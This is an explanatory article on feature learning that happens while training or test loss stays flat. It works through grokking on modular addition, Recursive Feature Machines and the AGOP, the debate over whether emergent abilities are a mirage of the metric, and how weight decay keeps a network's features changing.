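# Feature learning without improvement in loss, and what it means for generalisation theory

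## The question and the concepts it needs

Machine learning fits a model to data by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs are close to known answers. A loss function measures the remaining error as a single number. The training loss is the average of this number over the examples used in training, and the test loss is its average over examples not used in training. People who train models track both losses, and when both stop changing, it is natural to infer that learning has stopped.

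A neural network passes its input through layers of simple weighted units. It computes properties of the input, called features, and bases its output on them. Feature learning happens when training changes which properties the model responds to, rather than just reweighting those it already responded to. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) studied a method whose training loss is zero throughout and concluded that "feature learning can happen independently of improvements in both training and test loss". This is surprising because features help the model get the answers right, so one would expect better features to come with lower loss. The researchers added that the effect is hard to observe in neural networks, which need a non-zero training loss to train at all, and that existing generalisation theory, the mathematics of why models do well on unseen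 data, does not easily explain it.

### One sentence, three claims

The quoted sentence combines claims that require different evidence. Features might improve while the training loss does not fall, while the test loss does not fall, or while neither falls.

When only the training loss is flat, improvement may still be visible in the test loss, which is measured on held-out examples. When only the test loss is flat, the falling training loss is an obvious candidate for what drives feature learning, and only the delay in the benefit needs explaining. When neither loss falls, both usual signs of progress are missing. Mallinar and colleagues observed this in the early iterations of their method, before the test loss dropped.

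Training and test loss can also plateau together near their starting values. Some experiments train the model on fresh examples throughout, and some theory trains it on the exact average loss over all possible inputs. In both settings the two losses are practically equal. This kind of plateau is less strange because the model has not fitted anything yet and plenty of error remains to change its features.

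Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, moves each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss. Under the squared loss (the squared difference between output and label), every term of that slope contains the remaining error as a factor. When a network matches every training label exactly, the slope is therefore zero and gradient descent stops changing the weights. The loss must be above zero for the weights to change, but it need not be falling, so a network may go on changing while its loss stays at a steady positive value.

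### Loss, accuracy and margin

Most of the networks in this literature are classifiers. They score each possible answer, or class, and pick the class with the highest score. Accuracy is the share of examples classified correctly. The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so the example is classified correctly whenever its margin is positive. A model that classifies every training example correctly has fitted its training data.

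The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, also depends on confidence. It converts the scores into probabilities and charges the model minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, use an equivalent form: the loss on one example is log(1 + Σ e^(−gap)), where the sum runs over the wrong classes and each gap is the lead of the correct class over one of them. With p classes and the same margin m over every rival, this becomes

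log(1 + (p − 1)e^(−m)).

For p = 31 the formula gives the following values.

| Margin m | Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.3% | 3.41 | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.62 | 100% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 100% |

A uniform guess over 31 classes has a loss of log 31, or about 3.43. The model in the top row is perfectly accurate, but its loss is barely lower than this. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point out that a fitted network can have any training loss between zero and log p.

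The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. For example, a model might have a margin of 10 on 99 out of 100 examples, while on the remaining one the correct class trails every rival by 2. Its average loss is about 0.06, far below the 3.41 of the model in the top row, but it makes one mistake and the other model makes none. Accuracy can also stay the same while the loss improves a great deal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical model whose probability for the correct class rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example, while one wrong class stays slightly ahead. The loss falls from 4.6 to 0.8, but accuracy remains zero throughout.

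Squared loss and cross-entropy also differ in whether they can reach zero, which matters for the claim. Squared loss is exactly zero at interpolation, when the outputs equal the labels. Cross-entropy is positive at any finite margin, and without some restraint on the weights it can keep slowly decreasing as the scores grow. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, can instead hold it at a positive level.

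### Modular addition and grokking

Much of the evidence comes from one toy problem, modular addition. For a prime p, the model receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must return the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Each number is encoded as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries that are all zero except for a one in the position of that number. With p = 3, the sum 1 + 2 = 0 becomes the input (0 1 0 | 0 0 1) with the label (1 0 0). Any two different one-hot vectors are the same distance apart, so the encoding contains no information about the order of the numbers, such as the fact that 4 is next to 5.

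The p² possible pairs form a table. The experimenter trains the model on a random part of the table and tests it on the rest, so training and test examples come from the same source. The model can get the training pairs right by memorising them, which doesn't help with the others, or by computing something that works for the whole table. The task appeals to researchers because they know the rule and can look for it inside the model.

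Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) on such tables for a dozen operations, including modular addition. Their best-known curve is for division modulo 97, with half the table as training data. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. They named this effect grokking, meaning generalisation that arrives long after the model has fitted its training data. Zhao measures the delay by dividing the time at which test accuracy passes a threshold by the time at which training accuracy does, and warns that the result depends on the threshold.

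Networks trained on addition behave in the same way. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113. The networks fitted those pairs early but reached near-perfect test accuracy only after around 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda and colleagues found that the trained networks turn each number into a rotation around a circle, at a handful of frequencies, and add the angles.

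### Three senses of "flat"

Writers on grokking call a curve flat in at least three senses, and a result in one sense need not hold in another.

Hardly any network has an exactly constant loss. The kernel method of Mallinar and colleagues has an exactly constant training loss because it solves for a perfect fit to the training data at every iteration.

More often the loss varies within some tolerance, which the claim must then state. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan divide the largest loss in a stretch of training by the smallest and subtract one. A 10% plateau is a stretch on which the result stays at or below 0.1, checked at every update. The choice of loss curve matters as much as the percentage. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (Kumar, 2026) studies runs in which the loss alternates between a higher and a lower value at each step for thousands of steps. The average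 of two neighbouring steps is nearly flat in these runs, though the raw loss is not. Very small losses can look flat while changing a lot in relative terms. A thousandfold fall from 0.001 to 0.000001 is invisible on an ordinary linear plot.

The curve may also be flat only in accuracy, as in the well-known figure from Power and colleagues. While test accuracy on division stayed near chance, test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, and only then began to fall. A rising loss does fit the phrase "without improvement", but it is ambiguous evidence for hidden progress. Growing confidence in wrong answers can raise the test loss by more than better features lower it, so the curve doesn't show whether the features were improving or staying the same.

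### Features, kernels and the AGOP

A network's final linear layer, called the readout, combines the features into class scores. A poor readout gives poor answers even when the features are good, which is one reason the loss may not reflect the quality of the features.

A kernel predictor instead compares a new input x with every training input xᵢ using a fixed similarity formula k, the kernel, and outputs the weighted sum Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ). Solving linear equations gives weights αᵢ that reproduce all the training labels, so the training loss does not fall gradually. But because the similarity formula never changes, an ordinary kernel predictor learns no features. Mallinar and colleagues used a Recursive Feature Machine, which adds feature learning by alternating between an exact kernel fit and a reweighting of the inputs.

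The reweighting uses the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. For a predictor f and n training inputs,

G = (1/n) Σ J(xᵢ) J(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where J(xᵢ) holds the derivative of every output with respect to every input coordinate at xᵢ. The result is a square matrix with one row and one column per input coordinate, and its leading eigenvectors are the input directions in which a small change moves the output most. Suppose f has one output and depends on its inputs only through x₁ + x₂. Its gradient then always points along (1, 1), and that is the only direction the AGOP picks out. Any differentiable predictor has an AGOP, so the same measurement applies to kernels and to networks.

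The AGOP also suggests one way features could improve while the loss stays high. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, notes that multiplying f by a constant rescales the matrix without changing its eigenvectors. A network whose outputs are all close to zero has about the same loss as one that always outputs zero, whichever directions those outputs depend on. The network can therefore learn the right directions well before its outputs are large enough to affect the loss.

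How much a model's features change depends on the kind of training. In lazy training, the features stay almost where they started and the model mostly reweights them, while in rich training the features change substantially.

### Better by which measure?

To say that features improved while the loss did not, one needs a measure of improvement other than the loss. Three are in use.

The most common measure is resemblance to a target. Mallinar and colleagues took the cosine similarity between the AGOP at each iteration and the AGOP of the finished model. They also used a task-specific measure, circulant deviation, which is zero when a block of the matrix is constant along its wrapped diagonals. They found this pattern in models that had solved modular arithmetic. As they acknowledge, both measures need hindsight, since the first requires the finished model and the second requires an understanding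 of its solution. The similarity score also ends at one by construction, even in a run that ends in pure memorisation, so a rising curve is meaningful only if the endpoint is good. *Awakening of the Buddha* avoids this problem because it uses tasks in which the answer depends on a known set of input directions, and measures alignment with those directions. Modular addition has no such unique reference, because many different functions of real-valued inputs agree on the one-hot vectors.

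The final features may also keep changing. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of a network's input layer, roughly the number of directions the layer makes real use of, and found it still shrinking tens of thousands of steps after the network had generalised. At grokking, networks trained with two neighbouring limits on weight size had effective ranks of about 46 and 48. After long training, the ranks were about 42 and 12. A score for resemblance to the final features would therefore depend heavily on when training stopped.

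A more practical test is whether the features are useful to a refit. The experimenter freezes the features, fits a new readout to them and checks how well it predicts, without putting the new readout back into the model. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fit the readout on training pairs only and score it on the others, so it never sees the answers it is tested on. *Awakening of the Buddha* gives the readout the same limit on its coefficients before and after training, because unlimited coefficients could amplify a weak signal that was present before training. The refit measures what a well-fitted readout could extract from the features, which may be more than the network's own readout extracts. Its result can also differ sharply from that of a resemblance test. In one of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's constructions, the refit is accurate from the first update, while the share of feature activity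 that depends on a + b alone remains tiny.

Neither test shows that the model uses the property it detects, and on a strict definition a property the model does not use is not a feature. The third measure, causal effect, tests for use by removing the feature and measuring how performance changes. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the few frequencies their transformer relied on, its performance dropped to chance. Deleting the other 95% slightly improved it. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of test on transformers that add binary numbers. In the 16-bit model, erasing the direction that encoded the carry raised the loss from below one billionth to 0.03. Erasing a digit of the first operand, which the calculation also requires, had no effect. In the 32-bit model, the same erasure severely damaged performance.

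The 16-bit model may still have used that digit. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why. If a model stores a quantity in two coordinates, and the researcher's probe (a small classifier trained to read the quantity off the activations) uses only one of them, deleting that coordinate leaves the other copy intact. Performance collapses if the model reads the deleted copy and is unchanged if it reads the other, even though the information remains available in both cases. Jiang found this pattern in small sequence models, where a new probe fitted after the deletion recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. The same doubt applies to the experiment by Naidu and colleagues, which erased one direction per position.

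Removing a feature to test its role is especially difficult during a plateau, where the claim most depends on that test. If a model is still performing at chance, deleting a half-formed feature will barely change its test loss. Nanda and colleagues partly avoided this problem by deleting everything except the key frequencies, and the loss of what remained began to improve before the network grokked. But they could identify those frequencies only because they had already analysed the fully trained network.

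## A kernel method whose training loss is always zero

The Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) always has zero training loss, so a falling training loss cannot explain why its features improve. The experiments of Mallinar and colleagues are therefore the clearest evidence that features can improve while training and test loss both stay constant, though they also show that this claim depends heavily on what "improve" means.

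### How the algorithm works

An RFM uses a square matrix M, with one row and one column per input coordinate. M sets how much each coordinate and each pair of coordinates counts when the kernel compares two inputs. M starts as the identity matrix, so every coordinate counts equally at first. Mallinar and colleagues used two kernels, the quadratic kernel (xᵀMx′)² and the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)/L) with L = 2.5. The Gaussian kernel shrinks as two inputs move apart.

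Each iteration begins by fitting a predictor. The algorithm evaluates the kernel on every pair of the n training inputs to form an n × n matrix K, then solves Kα = y for the weights α. The prediction for the jth training input is the jth entry of Kα, which equals that input's label, so the training loss is zero, up to rounding error, however good or bad M is.

The algorithm then computes the AGOP of this predictor and replaces M with the AGOP's matrix square root (the symmetric matrix which, multiplied by itself, gives the AGOP). Taking the square root does not change the eigenvectors, but it reduces the gap between strong and weak directions. The algorithm then builds a new K from the new M and solves again.

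The RFM update depends on how steeply the predictor's output changes with its inputs. The output still changes with the inputs when the predictor matches every label, so a perfect fit does not stop the update. It does stop gradient descent, whose update has the remaining error as a factor.

### A worked example with one training point

The smallest example has two input coordinates and a single training point, x = (2, 1), with label 2. The true rule is y = x₁, so the second coordinate is irrelevant. We use the linear kernel xᵀMx′, whose predictors have the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and keep only the diagonal of the AGOP.

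With M equal to the identity, the weights must be a multiple of the training input (2, 1). The multiple that fits the label, 2, is (0.8, 0.4). The slope of this predictor is (0.8, 0.4) everywhere, so the diagonal of the AGOP is (0.64, 0.16) and its square root is (0.8, 0.4). In the next fit, the weights must be a multiple of (0.8 × 2, 0.4 × 1) = (1.6, 0.4), and the multiple that fits the label is (0.889, 0.222). Every iteration doubles the ratio of the first weight to the second.

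| Iteration | Weights | Output at (2, 1), label 2 | Output at (0, 1), true answer 0 | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.4) | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | (0.889, 0.222) | 2 | 0.222 | 1.111 |
| 3 | (0.941, 0.118) | 2 | 0.118 | 1.059 |
| Limit | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The predictor fits the training point exactly throughout while its weights approach the true rule. (The full AGOP would not do this. With one training point it contains a single direction, that of the current weights, and the next fit would return the same weights for ever.)

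The example shows only half of the claim, because the test loss falls while the training loss stays at zero. The error at any input is w₂(x₂ − x₁/2), which shrinks with w₂ at every iteration.

It also involves some luck, because the same training point and label fit the rule y = 2x₂. If that were the true rule, the algorithm would take exactly the same steps and the test loss would rise. The outcome depends on a preference built into the algorithm. For linear predictors, *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) identified this preference by showing that a linear RFM is a version of iteratively reweighted least squares, a classical method for finding solutions with few non-zero weights. With the square root used here, and a tiny constant added to keep the mathematics well behaved, its resting points are the exact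 fits with the smallest sum of absolute weights. In the table, that sum falls from 1.2 towards 1, whereas the alternative solution (0, 2) has a sum of 2.

So a quantity falls steadily while the training loss stays at zero, but it measures the simplicity of the fit rather than its accuracy. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Features at Convergence Theorem* that a similar description holds approximately for kernels that depend only on xᵀMx′, including the quadratic kernel. In their analysis, the AGOP update is a proxy for an update that lowers the sum of the kernel's loss and a penalty on the size of the reweighting.

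### The modular arithmetic experiment

The full claim also requires the test loss to stay flat. Mallinar and colleagues trained RFMs on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. Addition has 3,721 possible pairs, and each input has 122 coordinates, 61 for each number, so M is a 122 × 122 matrix.

With the quadratic kernel, the test loss stayed large and roughly constant for about the first eight of 30 iterations, while test accuracy stayed near zero. The loss then dropped and accuracy rose sharply to 100%. In a run on addition modulo 59, the test loss began to improve around iteration 10, and accuracy followed a few iterations later. The researchers call the early test loss "approximately constant" but set no tolerance, so the term applies only loosely.

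M changed throughout training. It divides into four 61 × 61 blocks. When the kernel compares the pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′), the diagonal blocks compare a with a′ and b with b′, while the off-diagonal blocks compare a with b′ and b with a′. By the end of training on addition, the off-diagonal blocks were circulant, meaning each row was the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Such a block looks striped because the entries along each wrapped diagonal are equal.

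The researchers tracked this change with two measures. One of them, circulant deviation, applies to a single off-diagonal block A. It is the sum of the squared differences between each entry and the average of its wrapped diagonal, divided by the sum of the squares of all entries in A. This is the share of A's sum of squares that would be lost by replacing every entry with its diagonal's average.

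The other measure, AGOP alignment, can be computed without knowing about the stripes. It is the cosine similarity between the current AGOP and the final one, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers.

Both measures improved almost linearly over the first iterations, while the test loss did not change. Mallinar and colleagues report a similar pattern in small neural networks and cite it as evidence against theories in which feature learning starts late.

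For multiplication and division, the stripes appear only after the numbers are reordered. Every non-zero number modulo 61 is a power of 2, and listing the numbers by their exponents turns products into sums. Modulo 5, for instance, 2 is 2¹ and 3 is 2³, so their product is 2⁴, which is 1. Without the reordering, the blocks for multiplication have no visible pattern even after training. Someone who did not know to reorder the numbers could have inspected the matrix during the plateau and missed the progress.

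In another experiment, a single RFM learned two tasks at once, x + y and x² + y² modulo 61, with an extra input bit indicating which task to solve. Performance on the two tasks improved suddenly at different iterations.

### Why stripes solve the task

When M is the identity, the kernel's similarity depends only on how many numbers two pairs share in the same position. In an addition task, a training pair that shares exactly one number with a held-out pair must have a different sum, so the nearest training examples all have the wrong label. This would explain why early test accuracy is near zero rather than the 1 in 61 expected from guessing.

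Circulant blocks allow a better comparison of pairs. If c(d) is the value on stripe d, then for two pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′) that differ in both positions, xᵀMx′ is a constant plus c(a′ − b) + c(a − b′). The pairs have the same sum exactly when those two differences are equal. For example, (1, 2) and (3, 0) both add up to 3, and the differences are 3 − 2 = 1 and 1 − 0 = 1. The pair (3, 1) adds up to 4, and comparing it with (1, 2) gives the differences 3 − 2 = 1 and 1 − 1 = 0.

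When the sums agree, both terms come from the same stripe, and the quadratic kernel squares their total. The average of (2c)² over all stripes is larger than the average of (c + c′)² over two unrelated stripes, by about twice the variance of the stripe values. So pairs with equal sums look more alike on average, almost regardless of the stripe values, as long as they are not all the same.

An experiment by Mallinar and colleagues supports this. They filled the first column of a block with random numbers between 0 and 1, shifted it to make a circulant, and transformed the inputs with the resulting matrix. An ordinary Gaussian kernel, with no feature learning, then learned addition and multiplication modulo 61, and did better than RFMs that had to find their own features. The RFM has to learn that the blocks should be striped, but random values for the stripes are enough.

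Boix-Adsera and colleagues got similar results after replacing the AGOP with a matrix derived from the conditions that hold when a network trained with weight decay stops changing. On addition modulo 61, with half the pairs as training data, both versions reached 100% test accuracy after a delay and produced striped blocks, though the stripes were different. Their version also showed a sudden transition on sparse parity, a task in which the answer depends on the product of a few hidden coordinates (four out of 50 in that run).

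The stripes also connect the kernel method to what researchers have found inside neural networks. The Fourier multiplication algorithm adds two numbers modulo p by turning each into a list of complex numbers. Let ω = e^(−2πi/p), so that multiplying by ω rotates a complex number by one pth of a circle. The list for a has the entry ω^(ja)/√p for each frequency j from 0 to p − 1. Multiplying the lists for a and b entry by entry adds the exponents, which gives the list for a + b divided by √p. The algorithm compares this product with the list for every candidate answer, and after rescaling the match is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others. With p = 3, the lists for 1 and 2 are (1, ω, ω²)/√3 and (1, ω², ω⁴)/√3. Since ω³ = 1, their product is (1, 1, 1)/3, which is the list for 0 divided by √3. Nanda and colleagues found that transformers do the same calculation with rotations at only a few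 of the frequencies.

The discrete Fourier transform diagonalises every circulant matrix. Mallinar and colleagues used this to prove that quadratic kernels with suitable circulant blocks compute exactly the Fourier multiplication algorithm. Unlike the experiment, the theorem assumes that the training data contain all p² pairs, so the only unseen inputs are those that are not one-hot. It also gives each output class its own matrix, whereas an RFM uses one matrix for all classes. Mallinar and colleagues conjecture that the same mechanism explains learning from part of the table.

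The preference for simplicity in linear RFMs also does not carry over to modular addition in an obvious way. Mallinar and colleagues give a solution to modular addition that depends on only four input directions. A method that favoured the fewest possible directions should find something like it, but the features that RFMs and networks learned are not low-rank.

### What refitting rules out

An RFM discards its predictor at every iteration and solves for a new one on the current features. Its flat test loss therefore cannot come from a poor, outdated readout, which can hide good features in a neural network.

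However, the test loss of an RFM is already measured after a refit, and it does not improve for about eight iterations. So if better features are those that support better predictions after a refit, the features do not get better during the plateau, at least for this kind of predictor. They only become more similar to a striped matrix or to the final feature matrix, and the kernel predictor cannot yet use that structure.

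Mallinar and colleagues took the matrices from an ordinary run on addition modulo 97 and, at each iteration, replaced the off-diagonal blocks with exactly circulant ones built from a column of the learned block. After a refit, the test loss was lower than in the original run and accuracy jumped earlier. The gain could mean that the learned structure was usable, but it may instead come from the structure that the researchers imposed. Random circulant blocks also solve the task, so a circulant built from almost any uneven column might have helped, whether or not the RFM had learned anything by then.

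The similarity calculation above may partly explain why half-formed stripes help so little. The advantage of pairs with equal sums depends on the variance of the stripe values, which grows with the square of their size. Stripes at a tenth of their final strength would therefore provide about a hundredth of the final advantage. The Gaussian kernel behaves in the same way when the stripes are weak. This is only a sketch, since it ignores the noise in the rest of the matrix and does not predict a delay of eight iterations.

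Linear RFMs, by contrast, need no such delay. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, worked out every iteration for data in which the outputs depend on a few input directions plus noise, and the inputs vary equally in all directions. With unlimited data, the first update identifies the relevant directions exactly. Later updates only change their weights. Leaving out a small smoothing constant, the squared feature weight q of a direction with strength σ follows

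qₜ₊₁ = σqₜ / (qₜ + λ), starting from q₀ = 1,

where λ is the strength of a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights in the predictor. With λ = 0.1, a direction of strength 1 goes to 0.909, then 0.901, and settles at 0.9. A direction of strength 0.05 goes to 0.045, then 0.016, and dies away. The algorithm keeps what is stronger than the penalty and suppresses the rest.

Any RFM reuses the same data at every iteration, which could let early errors in the features compound. Cheng and colleagues proved that this does not happen in this setting. With d input coordinates and n examples, the error in the feature matrix is of order √(d/n) at every iteration. However, the penalty and the noise keep the training loss above zero, so the theorem applies to a method closely related to the one that interpolates, and only for linear predictors.

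### Is the jump an artefact of the metric?

Researchers use the term "emergent abilities" for skills that are absent in small language models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models' output.

In their model, the chance of getting a single token (a word or part of one) right rises smoothly with model size, and a task counts as solved only if five tokens in a row are right. As the chance per token goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of a perfect answer goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The same outputs therefore give a sharp curve when scored by perfect answers and a straight line when scored by wrong tokens. Limited test data exaggerate the effect,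 because a success rate of one in a thousand looks like zero on a test of a hundred questions.

They tested this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. As model size increased, accuracy on longer answers jumped, while the number of token errors fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for an almost correct answer. The researchers also made image models appear to have emergent abilities by choosing a strict enough metric. They concluded that some of the reported emergent abilities of language models appear to be mirages, but not that language models have none.

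If the argument applied to RFMs, a continuous measure such as the test loss should have improved gradually before accuracy jumped, but it did not. Mallinar and colleagues also considered a subtler version of the objection. Their loss is an average over 61 outputs, so growing errors on the 60 incorrect outputs might hide a rising score for the correct one. They plotted the loss on the correct output alone and found that it closely tracked the total loss, including during the flat stretch.

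This answers the objection for the outputs they measured, though some other function of the outputs might still have changed. The result is also consistent with part of the mirage account, since one quantity did improve smoothly before the jump. But that quantity was a property of the features, whereas the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues concerned different ways of scoring fixed outputs. No rescoring would have revealed the improvement without knowledge of the solution.

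The reply also applies only to progress over iterations. Mallinar and colleagues also varied the amount of training data for addition modulo 97, running each RFM to convergence. Accuracy rose sharply when the training data covered about 25% of the addition table, but the test loss and the AGOP alignment changed gradually. They accept that emergence with more data may be a mirage in Schaeffer's sense. They could not examine model size, because a kernel method corresponds to a network of infinite width.

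For language models the evidence is mixed. The appendix of *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which Schaeffer and colleagues were answering, reports that cross-entropy on six tasks improved with model size while accuracy was still near chance. In the RFM, both loss and accuracy were flat. Other results count against the view that emergence is an artefact of the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two multiple-choice exams rose sharply only once the pre-training loss had fallen below a threshold, and that continuous metrics did not remove the tipping point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models differing only in their random seed fell into separate clusters on an addition task, even under a continuous error score. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside*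 (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all.

### When the features come out wrong

An RFM can change its features at zero training loss and never generalise. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) deliberately produced this failure in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*. For addition modulo 61, they trained on the 3,660 pairs of different numbers and tested on the 61 pairs of equal numbers, such as (4, 4). Test accuracy was 0%, even though the training set contained about 98% of all pairs.

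This happens because swapping the two numbers does not change their sum, and every training pair in this split has its mirror image in the training set too. The RFM learned only this symmetry. Apart from the main diagonal, its feature matrix had a single notable stripe in each off-diagonal block, which makes (a, b) similar to (b, a) and to little else. A double (a, a) is its own mirror image, so the stripe does not help the predictor with it.

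Breaking the symmetry fixed the problem. Moving one random pair from the training set to the test set raised the Gaussian kernel's accuracy from 0% to 98%. The quadratic kernel needed more moves, reaching 62% accuracy after 100 and 91% after 200. Moving pairs together with their mirror images did not help, however many the researchers moved. Even holding out a single pair can cause failure, because every pair is unchanged by exactly one symmetry of this general kind.

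Tomàs and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They started an RFM from the single-stripe matrix and trained it on a random half of the table for addition modulo 29. It got a test pair right exactly when the pair's mirror image was in the training set. These regularities are experimental and have not been proved. Symmetric data alone do not determine the result, since an RFM started from the stripe of a different symmetry solved the doubles perfectly.

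The result casts doubt on both progress measures. A block with one constant stripe is an exact circulant, so its circulant deviation is zero, the same as for features that solve the whole task. AGOP alignment always ends at one, whether or not the RFM generalises. During a plateau, neither measure could distinguish an RFM that was about to generalise from one that was stuck in this way.

RFMs fail in a different way when some training labels are wrong. Pasternak (2025), in *K-Inverse-RFM*, a master's thesis from the University of California San Diego, mislabelled a share of the training pairs for tasks modulo 61. Neural networks kept their test accuracy above 80%, while the RFMs' accuracy collapsed. With 32% of the labels wrong, the gap was 68 percentage points.

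An RFM must fit the wrong labels exactly, along with the right ones, but a kernel predictor can cope with this if it has good features. Pasternak tested this by taking the first-layer features of a network trained with 16% wrong labels and fitting an ordinary kernel predictor to them. On addition, this predictor was almost perfectly accurate at every noise level, and more accurate than the network itself. Random circulant features also helped a great deal. The RFM therefore failed because the AGOP update did not find good features.

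RFMs also fell behind when Pasternak drew the training pairs with replacement, which repeated some pairs and omitted others, and in six of seven experiments that left out a whole category of inputs. Poor features again accounted for most of the damage from resampling, but for only part of it when each number was represented by its remainders after division by several smaller primes. The networks also struggled with that format.

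The thesis proposes fixing the method by multiplying the labels by the inverse of the kernel matrix before fitting, adding a ridge penalty and averaging the AGOP over several recent iterations. On noisy addition and multiplication, these changes closed an average of 64% of the gap to neural networks. That figure may somewhat overstate the improvement, because Pasternak reports the best test result during training for every method. The modified method also no longer reproduces the original training labels, so its better features are not evidence about learning at zero training loss.

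## What keeps features moving once a network has fitted its data

Unlike an RFM, a network trained by gradient descent has no separate step for changing its features. The same error signal adjusts the weights of every layer, so a network that starts from a perfect fit under squared loss keeps its features, however poor they are.

### Why a positive training loss hides the effect

Mallinar and colleagues conclude that in networks trained this way, one cannot separate the emergence of an ability from the training loss. The error that changes the features is usually falling as they improve, so a sceptic can attribute the improvement to the falling loss.

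When gradient descent takes very small steps on a fixed training set, the training loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient. The same gradient moves the weights, so the loss is constant only while the weights do not change. For features to change at a constant training loss, something other than this gradient has to affect the weights. Weight decay, noise, large steps and update rules that rescale the gradient can all do this.

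Mallinar and colleagues also trained networks on the four operations modulo 61, with half the pairs as training data. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their input. They used squared loss and AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size and applies weight decay separately. The networks reached 100% training accuracy while test accuracy was still zero.

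For 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data), the feature measures improved while the test loss stayed large and did not improve. With 32 pairs per update, that is roughly 300 to 600 updates. The test loss on the correct output alone followed the same curve as the total.

The results were less consistent than in the RFM. AGOP alignment rose almost linearly from the start on all four operations, but circulant deviation improved early for multiplication and division and lagged for addition and subtraction. More importantly, the training loss fell gradually throughout, so these runs show features changing while the test loss is flat but leave open whether they can change when neither loss improves.

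The finished features did resemble those of the RFM. The first-layer weights formed the same striped blocks, and a matrix computed from them had a correlation of at least 0.92 with the square root of the AGOP. Giving networks the striped structure in advance also helped. With 17.5% of the pairs as training data, networks whose inputs had passed through a random circulant matrix reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks with ordinary inputs had not done so after 3,000.

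In another experiment, on addition with 40% of the pairs, networks trained on the squared loss alone did not grok. Adding either weight decay or a penalty on the size of the AGOP made them grok.

### The error that weight decay leaves behind

Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, so a network cannot settle at an exact fit. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much error remains and how that error changes the features.

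Their calculation uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a matrix with one row and one column for each output on each training example. Each entry is the dot product of two outputs' gradients with respect to the weights, so it measures how much a weight change that raises one output also raises the other. The eigenvectors of the matrix are patterns of output across the training set. Gradient descent corrects errors along each pattern at a rate set by its eigenvalue Λ. A small Λ means the current features represent the pattern poorly.

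Suppose that multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^D. This holds with D = 2 for a network with one hidden layer, ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) and no constant terms. Take one pattern, with target y and current output f. The loss gradient raises the output at the rate Λ(y − f). Weight decay of strength λ shrinks every weight at the rate λ, which lowers the output at the rate Dλf. The two cancel when Λ(y − f) = Dλf, and the fraction of the target still missing is then

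(y − f)/y = Dλ / (Λ + Dλ).

With D = 2 and λ = 0.01, a pattern of strength Λ = 1 is missing 0.02/1.02 of its target, or about 2%. A pattern of strength 0.02 is missing 0.02/0.04, or 50%. Training accuracy can still be perfect, because even if every output were half its target, the correct class would score 0.5 and all the others zero.

The λ in this formula is the weight decay relative to the scale of the loss, so it can be far larger than the weight decay setting used in training. In one run on addition modulo 97, Pracher and colleagues set the weight decay to 0.000025, but the equivalent λ was 2.9 because their loss was averaged over about 230,000 outputs.

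The remaining error then changes the kernel. For a single pattern in a network with D = 2, the approximate equation is

dΛ/dt = a(y − f) − 2λΛ.

Here a measures how much correcting the output along a pattern also strengthens the pattern, and the theory assumes that it is positive. Substituting the missing fraction for y − f gives

dΛ/dt = 2λ [ay / (Λ + 2λ) − Λ].

A pattern that is part of the target grows until Λ = −λ + √(λ² + ay). With λ = 0.01 and a = y = 1, Λ reaches 0.99, and about 2% of the target is still missing. A pattern absent from the target has y = 0, so its Λ shrinks to zero.

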